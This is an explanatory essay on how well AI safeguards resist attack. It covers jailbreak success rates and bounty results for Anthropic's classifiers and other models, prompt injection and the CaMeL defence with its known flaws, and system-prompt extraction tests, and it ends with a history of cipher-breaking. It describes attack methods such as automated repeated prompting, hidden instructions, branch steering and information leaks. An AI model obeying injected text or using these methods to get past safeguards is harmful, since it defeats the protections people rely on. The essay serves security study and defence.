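If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore only delays an attacker who can keep trying, and software can make attempts very quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers whose software sent thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request, until the model answered it.

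Real attempts aren't independent, so a formula that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose a model always answers one harmful question in 100 and always refuses the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats a refused question a hundred times gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

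An attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts were made. In a 2024 AISI test, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers tried the same attacks five times. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 90% success rate over five attempts corresponds to only 37% per attempt.

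Expert hours and money measure the work of inventing an attack, which a count of attempts leaves out. But they cover only the work of finding the first working attack, and copying it afterwards takes almost no time or money. Testers therefore give special attention to universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a subject. An unclaimed bounty is also ambiguous. If nobody claims a $15,000 reward, either nobody found an attack or someone found one and preferred to keep it.

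### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented commercial safeguard is a pair of filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company made the filters.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are forbidden.
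2. A language model writes many example questions and answers of each kind. Software then translates and rephrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

To cover a new danger, the company changes the list and generates new examples.

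Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a guarded prototype. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), there were 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a lower bound of 3,000. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

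The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version focused on blocking requests about chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, within the margin of error, but this was measured on the lenient version, not on the prototype used in the long human test. At a 4.4% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 16 independent attempts.

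A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. Over one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four entrants then did. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic points out that the demonstration helped attackers by grading answers immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off alarms. Both points are fair, but the earlier two-month test, which produced no universal jailbreak, still gave too favourable an impression.

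#### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report three changes. A single classifier now judges the answer together with the question, because further testing had got past the separate filters. A cheap first check decides which conversations need a more expensive one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

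0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares four systems. An attack is high-risk if it gets a system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Queries by testers | Added computing cost (first row = 100) | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
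| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. None of them got all eight questions answered. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

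But paid volunteers aren't the strongest attackers. Although they found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

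A successful attack may also be less useful to the attacker than it seems, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 hard science questions using two attacks of the kind that evaded the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A success rate that counts every answer equally does not measure this loss. But the loss varies between attacks, and AISI reports that its own universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as an unguarded model's.

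### Strong protection for a few subjects

Developers have concentrated their defences on a few dangerous subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's team of attackers, reports that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Testing the model only on biological misuse would therefore make it seem well defended overall.

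This unevenness also suggests that the progress doesn't come simply from models becoming more capable, since that should have improved resistance to attacks in every subject. AISI found almost no link between capability and robustness. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to investment in safeguards. Models whose weights anyone can download benefit least, because a user can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals.

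Protection may now be spreading to cyberattacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports using the same automated attacks on four models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost over $14,000.

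Expert attackers got a very different result on GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's safety report on the model states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques and modelled an attacker with little expertise, while AISI's specialists could invent new ones. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks AISI reported before release, though AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to an attacker with little expertise, and a skilled one might pay much less.

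### Cisco's test of 15 models

Outside the best-protected subjects, attacks on commercial models still often succeed. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in 2026. SC Media reports that single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%. Cisco calls these attacks prompt injections, but some were jailbreaks in the sense used here, such as users coaxing a model into producing hate speech.

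Conversations averaged about five prompts, so some of the increase could come from the extra attempts. The third column below gives the success rate that five independent single prompts would produce.

| Model | Single prompt | Five independent prompts (calculated) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 17% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63% | 73.3% |
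| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | over 99% | 30.9% |

For Claude and Grok, repetition alone would account for the whole increase. GPT-5.4 did about twice as badly in conversation as repetition alone would predict, which suggests that gradual persuasion works on it. Amazon's Nova Micro doesn't fit the pattern at all. The calculation is rough because the two sets of attacks probably differed in difficulty. If Cisco divided its 1,456 conversations evenly, each model had fewer than 100, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

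Cisco's figures are compatible with the evidence that some attacks now take more effort, because they cover many kinds of harmful content, whereas Anthropic's classifiers target a few kinds of weapon. The figures also come from a single round of tests, so they can't show whether models are improving. In those tests, turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a product's settings can make a large difference.

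### Altered photographs

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs so that a model perceives a different picture from the one people see. Better refusals don't help against this attack, which worked 22% to 100% of the time on six commercial models. They built the altered photographs using public image models, and attribute their success on commercial ones to low-level visual features that many models share. Pictures designed to make a model break its rules transfer much less reliably from one model to another.

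The attack is limited because the model's answers still match what it perceives, so a doctored photograph alone can't make it state that a famous person died today. An attacker who also controls the question can come closer to this result. In one example, people see a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, but the model perceives a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked "who is it?", the model gives Musk's name, and readers wrongly infer that he has died.

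Many such conversations contain no forbidden request or answer, so a filter for dangerous text would not flag them. The measured success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the attacker could test many altered pictures privately and publish only one that works. The effort required for these attacks has barely risen, since the methods are about a decade old.

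### When one success is enough

The evidence from commercial models supports a slightly more favourable view than that of Rando and colleagues, who see hardly any improvement in the worst case. If experts now need hours instead of minutes, the worst case has improved against attackers with little time or skill, but a well-funded team can still put in 7 hours of work in a single day.

How much a lower attack success rate matters depends on how much harm one success can do. For insults or bad advice, cutting the rate from 86% to 4.4% prevents most of the harm. For help with a serious attack, one success may be enough, and a more capable model gives the attacker more help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its usual safeguards, broke into a simulated company network in just over five hours. AISI had spent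 five months building and securing the test. The network had no human defenders, so real targets could be harder. But a jailbreak that preserved those abilities would help an attacker far more than jailbreaking a 2024 chatbot did, so safeguards have to improve just to keep the risk constant.

The choice of target also affects which failures count. Anthropic's first bounty set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasoned that a novice trying to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions in a row. That makes sense for weapons that take many difficult steps to build, but much less for subjects where one good answer is enough to cause harm.

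### Can a defence that outsiders can't inspect earn trust?

Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system, and outsiders can't download the classifiers. This secrecy helps defenders because attackers can't calculate gradients or practise on a private copy, and each failed attempt on the real service may expose them.

The drawback, as Rando and colleagues pointed out, is that outsiders can't test such a system properly. (Rando and Carlini both work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.) Relying on the secrecy of a classifier's weights also conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows only a small, replaceable secret. The weights are neither small nor easy to replace, and every answer or refusal reveals a little about them.

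External testing can still find faults that an inspection of the classifier would miss. During Anthropic's first bounty, one entrant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was an error in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

However, a test of a closed system goes out of date when the developer changes the system. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The independent result therefore applied only to the earlier version, and users had to rely on OpenAI's word for the final one.

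Comparisons over time are also hard to check. AISI doesn't name the two models behind its 10-minute and 7-hour figures, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Business Standard's *Explained* describes a first attempt at a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The scale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A shared scale would make results easier to compare, but the companies that wrote it also have an interest in the scores.

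People could place limited trust in a closed defence if skilled outsiders tested a named version, were free to publish their failures and successes, and tested it again after every important change. Developers could also give a few testers the classifiers' weights in confidence, which would allow the white-box attacks that exposed weaknesses in many image defences. Anthropic's classifiers meet part of this standard, since the company has paid outsiders to attack them and published several of the failures. The public has much less evidence about the defences of most commercial models.

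## Can a system be secure when the model inside it can be fooled?

The defences for language models in the last two sections try to stop attacks from fooling the model. Another approach, from computer security, is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and limit what it can do when they succeed. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and has no tool for sending anything may still be fooled into writing a false summary, but it can't leak a file.

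*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

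SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Many early websites built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. If a form asked for a surname, an attacker could type something that ended the surname and began a new command, and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and the surname separately, so the database never runs anything in the surname as a command.

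Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but may never be fixed as completely, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model receives the request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore commands inside it, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

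He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model, such as limiting its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a bad use for a language model.

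This explains well why training can't provide a guarantee, but not how rare successful attacks could become. It applies to a single model that reads both commands and data, and a system with two models can restore some of the separation.

### CaMeL on one example

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a system designed to stay secure even when a model inside it is fooled. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds an interpreter that runs the plan and tracks where every value came from.

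Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last message, which also gives his address. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
message  = get_last_message("Bob")
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", message)
title    = ask_reader("Find the document he wants", message)
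document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter then runs the program.

1. It fetches the message and attaches labels, called capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that these record a value's sources and who may read it.
2. It passes the message to the reading model, which returns an address and a title. The interpreter labels both as coming from the message.
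3. It fetches the document, whose label lists its permitted readers.
4. Before sending the email, it runs a policy, which is a small function that looks at the action, its inputs and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the policy might require the recipient to be a permitted reader of the document. If the check fails, the system can refuse or ask the user.

An attacker might hide an instruction in the message, telling the system to forward every file to a stranger. This fails because the planning model never sees the instruction and the reading model has no tool for carrying it out. A cleverer attacker might instruct the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Having two models doesn't prevent this, because the plan is unchanged and only the address is wrong. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*,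 acknowledges that his design had this flaw. CaMeL's policy catches the attack because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists an altered file name as another change that CaMeL can stop. With the policy above, CaMeL stops it only if Bob isn't allowed to read the substituted file; otherwise, he receives the wrong document.

### What CaMeL guarantees

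The first guarantee is that untrusted data can't add an action to the plan. It can only affect which existing branches the interpreter follows. This guarantee needs no policies and holds even if an attacker completely controls the reading model's answers. The second guarantee is that no action breaks a policy, and it depends on correct labels and the right policies. Neither guarantee ensures that the content is true, so an attacker can still falsify a summary.

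The labels aren't always correct. Garby, Gordon and Sands found several faults in CaMeL's interpreter (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). For instance, untrusted text could count as trusted after the program inserted it into a longer text.

Another, subtler fault can leak information through a line of code that doesn't run. Suppose a plan sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if an account balance is low, and then emails an outsider only if "rich" is still true. The email reveals that the balance is high. The interpreter labels "rich" as secret only when it runs the line that changes the variable. With a high balance it skips that line, so "rich" is never labelled secret and the policy allows the email. Garby and colleagues built a replacement language with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

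CaMeL's first guarantee also fails when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. The main agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and planned an extra email to an outside address.

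Their remedy resembles a parameterised query in that agents send each other instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy.

### The cost in usefulness

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) says CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers gave lower figures. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL succeeded on AgentDojo's banking tasks 67% or 71% of the time without policies, depending on the model, and 37.5% of the time with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29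 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own designs, and their set-ups differed from the original, so their results don't refute the 77% figure. But they suggest that a new user of CaMeL might lose more than seven percentage points.

The banking test also shows how much protection comes from the fixed plan alone. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. Even with policies off, only 1 of 240 completed attacks succeeded with one model and 4 of 382 with the other. Turning policies on stopped these remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. The test probably understates the value of the policies, because AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on changing addresses and amounts, which only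 the policies protect.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from fixing the plan too early. An ordinary agent can read a result and search again if needed, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan must cover every window that might appear. Plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches each, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The paper's system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

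Better planning models reduce the loss. With CaMeL on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the loss averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. More precise policies also help. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo. Under a strict policy, 33.2% of ordinary tasks succeeded, compared with 62.5% under one with separate rules for individual actions and inputs. Attack success rates were 0.6% and 0.9%, respectively.

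A 0% attack success rate is therefore a weak basis for choosing between designs. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a simple defence that limits which tools the agent can use also reached 0%, but the agent completed only 25% of tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. GPT-5.5 had a 0% rate with no defence in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and so did GPT-5 Mini against AgentDojo's fixed attack.

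### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which actions are acceptable and keep the rules up to date, a burden CaMeL's designers acknowledge. If the rules are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for permission, and users who are asked too often start approving everything. If a rule is missing, the system won't block the actions it would have covered. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserted harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model, and attributes four of the failures to an incomplete policy.

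Nikolaou and colleagues respond with CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks a whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a company might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT searches the possible paths through the plan, finds one that breaks the rule, and returns it to the planning model for correction. It can also translate rules from ordinary language into logic. This makes policies easier to write and enforce, but people still have to know which rules they need.

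### Attacks that stay within the plan

Some attacks, including a kind that Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering", use only actions that the plan allows. Many of their plans include a step that closes a cookie notice, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicks it as planned and arrives at the attacker's website. Policies help little here, because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but designed attacks that could get past each check.

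Sometimes the user lets untrusted text decide what the system does. The agent that Garby and colleagues built with their proven language withstood all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. The system can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one by tracking where the instructions came from. It can block every payment based on a file, but then it can't do what the user asked.

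An approved destination can also receive the wrong content. Singh and Srinivasa tested an agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service, and a hidden instruction told it to include a secret. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. They then added a check for complete lines from the secret file, but two attacks evaded it by sending the secret value without the start of its line.

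### When a simple filter is enough

Checking content is much easier when the defender knows exactly what must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested a chatbot with three secret codes in its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round to extract the codes, learning from the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both chatbot and attacker. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks.

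| Configuration | First near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | Round 9 |
| Screening the user's input with fixed patterns and a second model | Round 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | Round 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
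| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences except the output filter | None, but 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks |

The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. An attacker can persuade the model to reveal a code, but can't persuade a text search to miss it. In repeated tests, Deep and colleagues counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two configurations that included the filter.)

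The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the scoring, like the filter, searched for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out a code letter by letter or encoded it, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both. The test therefore shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but it does not establish that the secrets were safe.

They also conclude that every defence relying on the model broke, but the last row of the table complicates this. In 5,000 attacks, the combined defences without the output filter revealed some of the prompt but none of the secret codes. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single code would have scored 0.30. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

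A filter suits known secrets because it can search for a short, fixed list of strings. No such list exists for harmful answers, so developers use other models to filter those. Harmful actions can't be listed either, since a payment to a thief can look exactly like a payment to a landlord. Deep and colleagues suggest an even simpler way to protect known secrets, which is to keep them out of the prompt and let a separate program use them.

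### From research to products

By 2026 there were several alternatives to CaMeL's strict division into two models. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a single agent whose programs run only if they pass a check on where data may flow. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, and only one attack counted as successful. But because the agent has no plan fixed in advance, its security depends entirely on that check. Progent, which applies fixed rules to every tool call, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and lowered ordinary task success only from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to figures quoted by Singh and Srinivasa.

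There are signs of interest outside universities. The NCSC post points developers to CaMeL's design, and Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, now works at the start-up AI Sequrity Company. But the results for these systems come from benchmarks, mostly with fixed attacks, rather than from long use by customers. The case for them is strongest where a developer can predict the steps of a task and list the acceptable recipients, as with routine payments, and much weaker for an assistant that has to decide what to do from what it reads.

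## How did cryptography arrive at designs that people trust?

Cryptography protects messages with ciphers, which use a secret key to turn readable plaintext into unreadable ciphertext and back. Banks, phones and web browsers rely on a cipher called AES, and nobody has come close to breaking it in practice since its designers published it in 1998. Most earlier ciphers failed, often long after their makers had vouched for them. Since 1998, a few designs that experts had examined for years have also failed.

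### Ciphers that people trusted too long

The Vigenère cipher dates from the 16th century and was reputed to be indecipherable. It treats letters as numbers from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a repeating keyword to the message, wrapping from Z back to A. A three-letter keyword therefore shifts every third letter by the same amount. If "the" occurs twice at a distance that is a multiple of three, both occurrences encrypt to the same three letters, so the distances between such repeats reveal the keyword's length. The attacker then has three simple ciphers, each with a single fixed shift, and can solve them by counting how often each letter appears.

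Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian major, published this attack in 1863. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught in Paris, wrote that he knew of almost nothing else in print on the subject. He blamed the poor state of military ciphers on ignorance of past attacks. He thought officers would avoid their blunders only once they had "learned the art of decrypting", in the translation given in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

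Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, which researchers also use as a rule for testing learned models. Another is that a cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not in theory, but he had no method for showing that a cipher met this requirement.

The number of possible keys was a poor measure of a cipher's security. Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, had roughly 10^20 daily settings. But it never encrypted a letter as itself, so codebreakers who guessed a phrase could rule out many of its possible positions in the message. Polish mathematicians first broke the military version in 1932, and British codebreakers read much of the wartime traffic. German officers investigated suspected leaks several times and kept concluding that the machine was safe.

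### Shannon's definition and a one-letter example

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, made it possible to prove that a cipher is secure. He set out his theory in a classified report in 1945 and published it in 1949, according to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Diffie (2015) traces both the 1949 publication and Shannon's better-known 1948 work, which founded information theory, back to the secret report.

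Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if seeing the ciphertext tells an enemy nothing new about the message. For every message m and ciphertext c,

P(m | c) = P(m).

The one-time pad meets this definition. The sender adds a random key as long as the message and uses each key only once. Suppose the message is a single letter, Y for "yes" or N for "no", and the enemy thinks Y has a probability of 70%. The sender adds a random number from 0 to 25, and the enemy intercepts a Q, which is number 16.

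1. If the message was Y (24), the key must have been 18, because 24 + 18 = 42, and 42 − 26 = 16.
2. If the message was N (13), the key must have been 3.
3. Each key has a probability of 1/26, so the probability of Y given Q is (0.7/26) / (0.7/26 + 0.3/26) = 0.7.

The enemy believed 70% before and believes 70% now. More computing power would not help, since both answers fit the ciphertext equally well.

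If the sender uses key 18 again for a second message, N, the enemy sees Q followed by F (5). Q is 11 places after F, just as Y is 11 places after N, so the messages must have been Y and then N. Perfect secrecy also doesn't stop an enemy from altering a message. An enemy who can't read the message can still turn a Y into an N by adding 15 to the ciphertext.

Shannon proved that every perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. With fewer keys, an enemy could decrypt the ciphertext with each one and rule out any message that never appeared. Most users can't exchange that much key material in advance, so they need a weaker goal. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls it computational security, meaning that the best algorithm for breaking the system needs at least N operations, for some very large N. Nobody has proved this for any practical cipher, because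 a proof would have to cover algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

### DES as a common target

In 1973 the forerunner of NIST asked for a cipher that the US government and businesses could both use. IBM designed one with some involvement from the National Security Agency (NSA), and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It repeats a scrambling step, called a round, 16 times. Each round mixes in part of the key, passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and rearranges the bits.

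The government published the algorithm but not the reasons behind its design. This still gave university researchers their first serious cipher that everyone could study and that banks used. They could also compare their progress, since an attack on eight rounds was an advance over an attack on six.

Critics complained from the start that the DES key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, proved them right with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. The rest of the design resisted attack much better.

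**Differential cryptanalysis.** Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published this method in 1990. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of plaintexts that differ in chosen bits. Let ⊕ compare two strings bit by bit and give 1 wherever they differ. Mixing in a key k leaves the difference between a and b unchanged:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Only the S-boxes make the next difference uncertain, and they produce some differences more often than others. In DES, Biham and Shamir found a difference that reappears after two rounds in about one pair out of 234. The probability that it repeats six times is (1/234)^6, or about 2^−47. Pairs that follow this pattern reveal key bits in the last rounds, and the remaining rounds add little work for the attacker. The attack therefore needs about 2^47 chosen plaintexts. This is less work than trying 2^55 keys, the average for a brute-force search, but the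 victim would have to encrypt more than 1,000 terabytes of the attacker's text.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis well because its designers already knew the method. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed in 1994 that they had discovered it by 1974, chosen the S-boxes to withstand it, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The designers of FEAL, a faster cipher that the Japanese company NTT published in 1987, did not know about it. Biham and Shamir broke FEAL's four-round version with eight chosen plaintexts, and for versions of up to 31 rounds their attack was faster than trying every key.

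**Linear cryptanalysis.** Mitsuru Matsui developed this method on FEAL and turned it on DES in 1993. He looked for equations between plaintext, ciphertext and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time. Suppose two independent equations each hold 75% of the time. Their sum holds when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. For n equations with biases ε₁ to εₙ, where a bias is the distance from one half, the combined bias is

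ε = 2^(n−1) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ,

and the attacker needs roughly 1/ε² plaintexts. Matsui reached a bias of about 2^−21 on DES. In 1994 he recovered a key from 2^43 plaintexts using twelve workstations for 50 days. He only had to know the plaintexts, not choose them. Four-round FEAL had needed five.

### Resistance by design

Once both attacks were public, designers could calculate how well a new cipher would resist them. The Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed Rijndael around such a calculation and presented the cipher to programmers in *Rijndael* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001).

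For any change to the input of Rijndael's S-box, the likeliest change to its output has a probability of at most 4/256, or 2^−6. The rest of each round spreads differences so widely that any pattern over four rounds must pass through at least 25 S-boxes. Its probability is then at most

(2^−6)^25 = 2^−150.

The largest bias of Rijndael's S-box in a linear attack is 2^−4. By Matsui's formula, 25 such biases over four rounds combine to 2^24 × 2^−100 = 2^−76, so the attack would need about 2^152 plaintexts. Only 2^128 exist, because the version of Rijndael that became AES encrypts 128-bit blocks. AES with its shortest key has ten rounds, well over the four in this calculation.

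These figures are strong evidence but not a complete proof, because they are calculated for one pattern at a time and as if the rounds were independent. They also cover only two kinds of attack.

### The AES competition

In 1997 NIST opened a competition to replace DES, with rules that addressed many of the old complaints. Anyone in the world could enter. Each cipher had to accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and entrants had to publish the full design, explain their choices, report the attacks they knew of, and give up royalties if they won.

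NIST accepted fifteen candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard in 1998 and asked the public to attack them. Many of the best attackers had entered ciphers themselves, so they had another reason to look for faults in their rivals' designs. Cryptographers found weaknesses in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 1999 NIST narrowed the field to MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

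Public analysis closed in May 2000. NIST announced Rijndael as its choice on 2 October and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. According to NIST's presentation of the selection, there were no known attacks on any of the five finalists and all appeared secure enough. NIST chose Rijndael for its combination of security, speed, efficiency and flexibility. Serpent, with 32 rounds, had a larger security margin but ran more slowly in software.

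### How far attacks on AES have got

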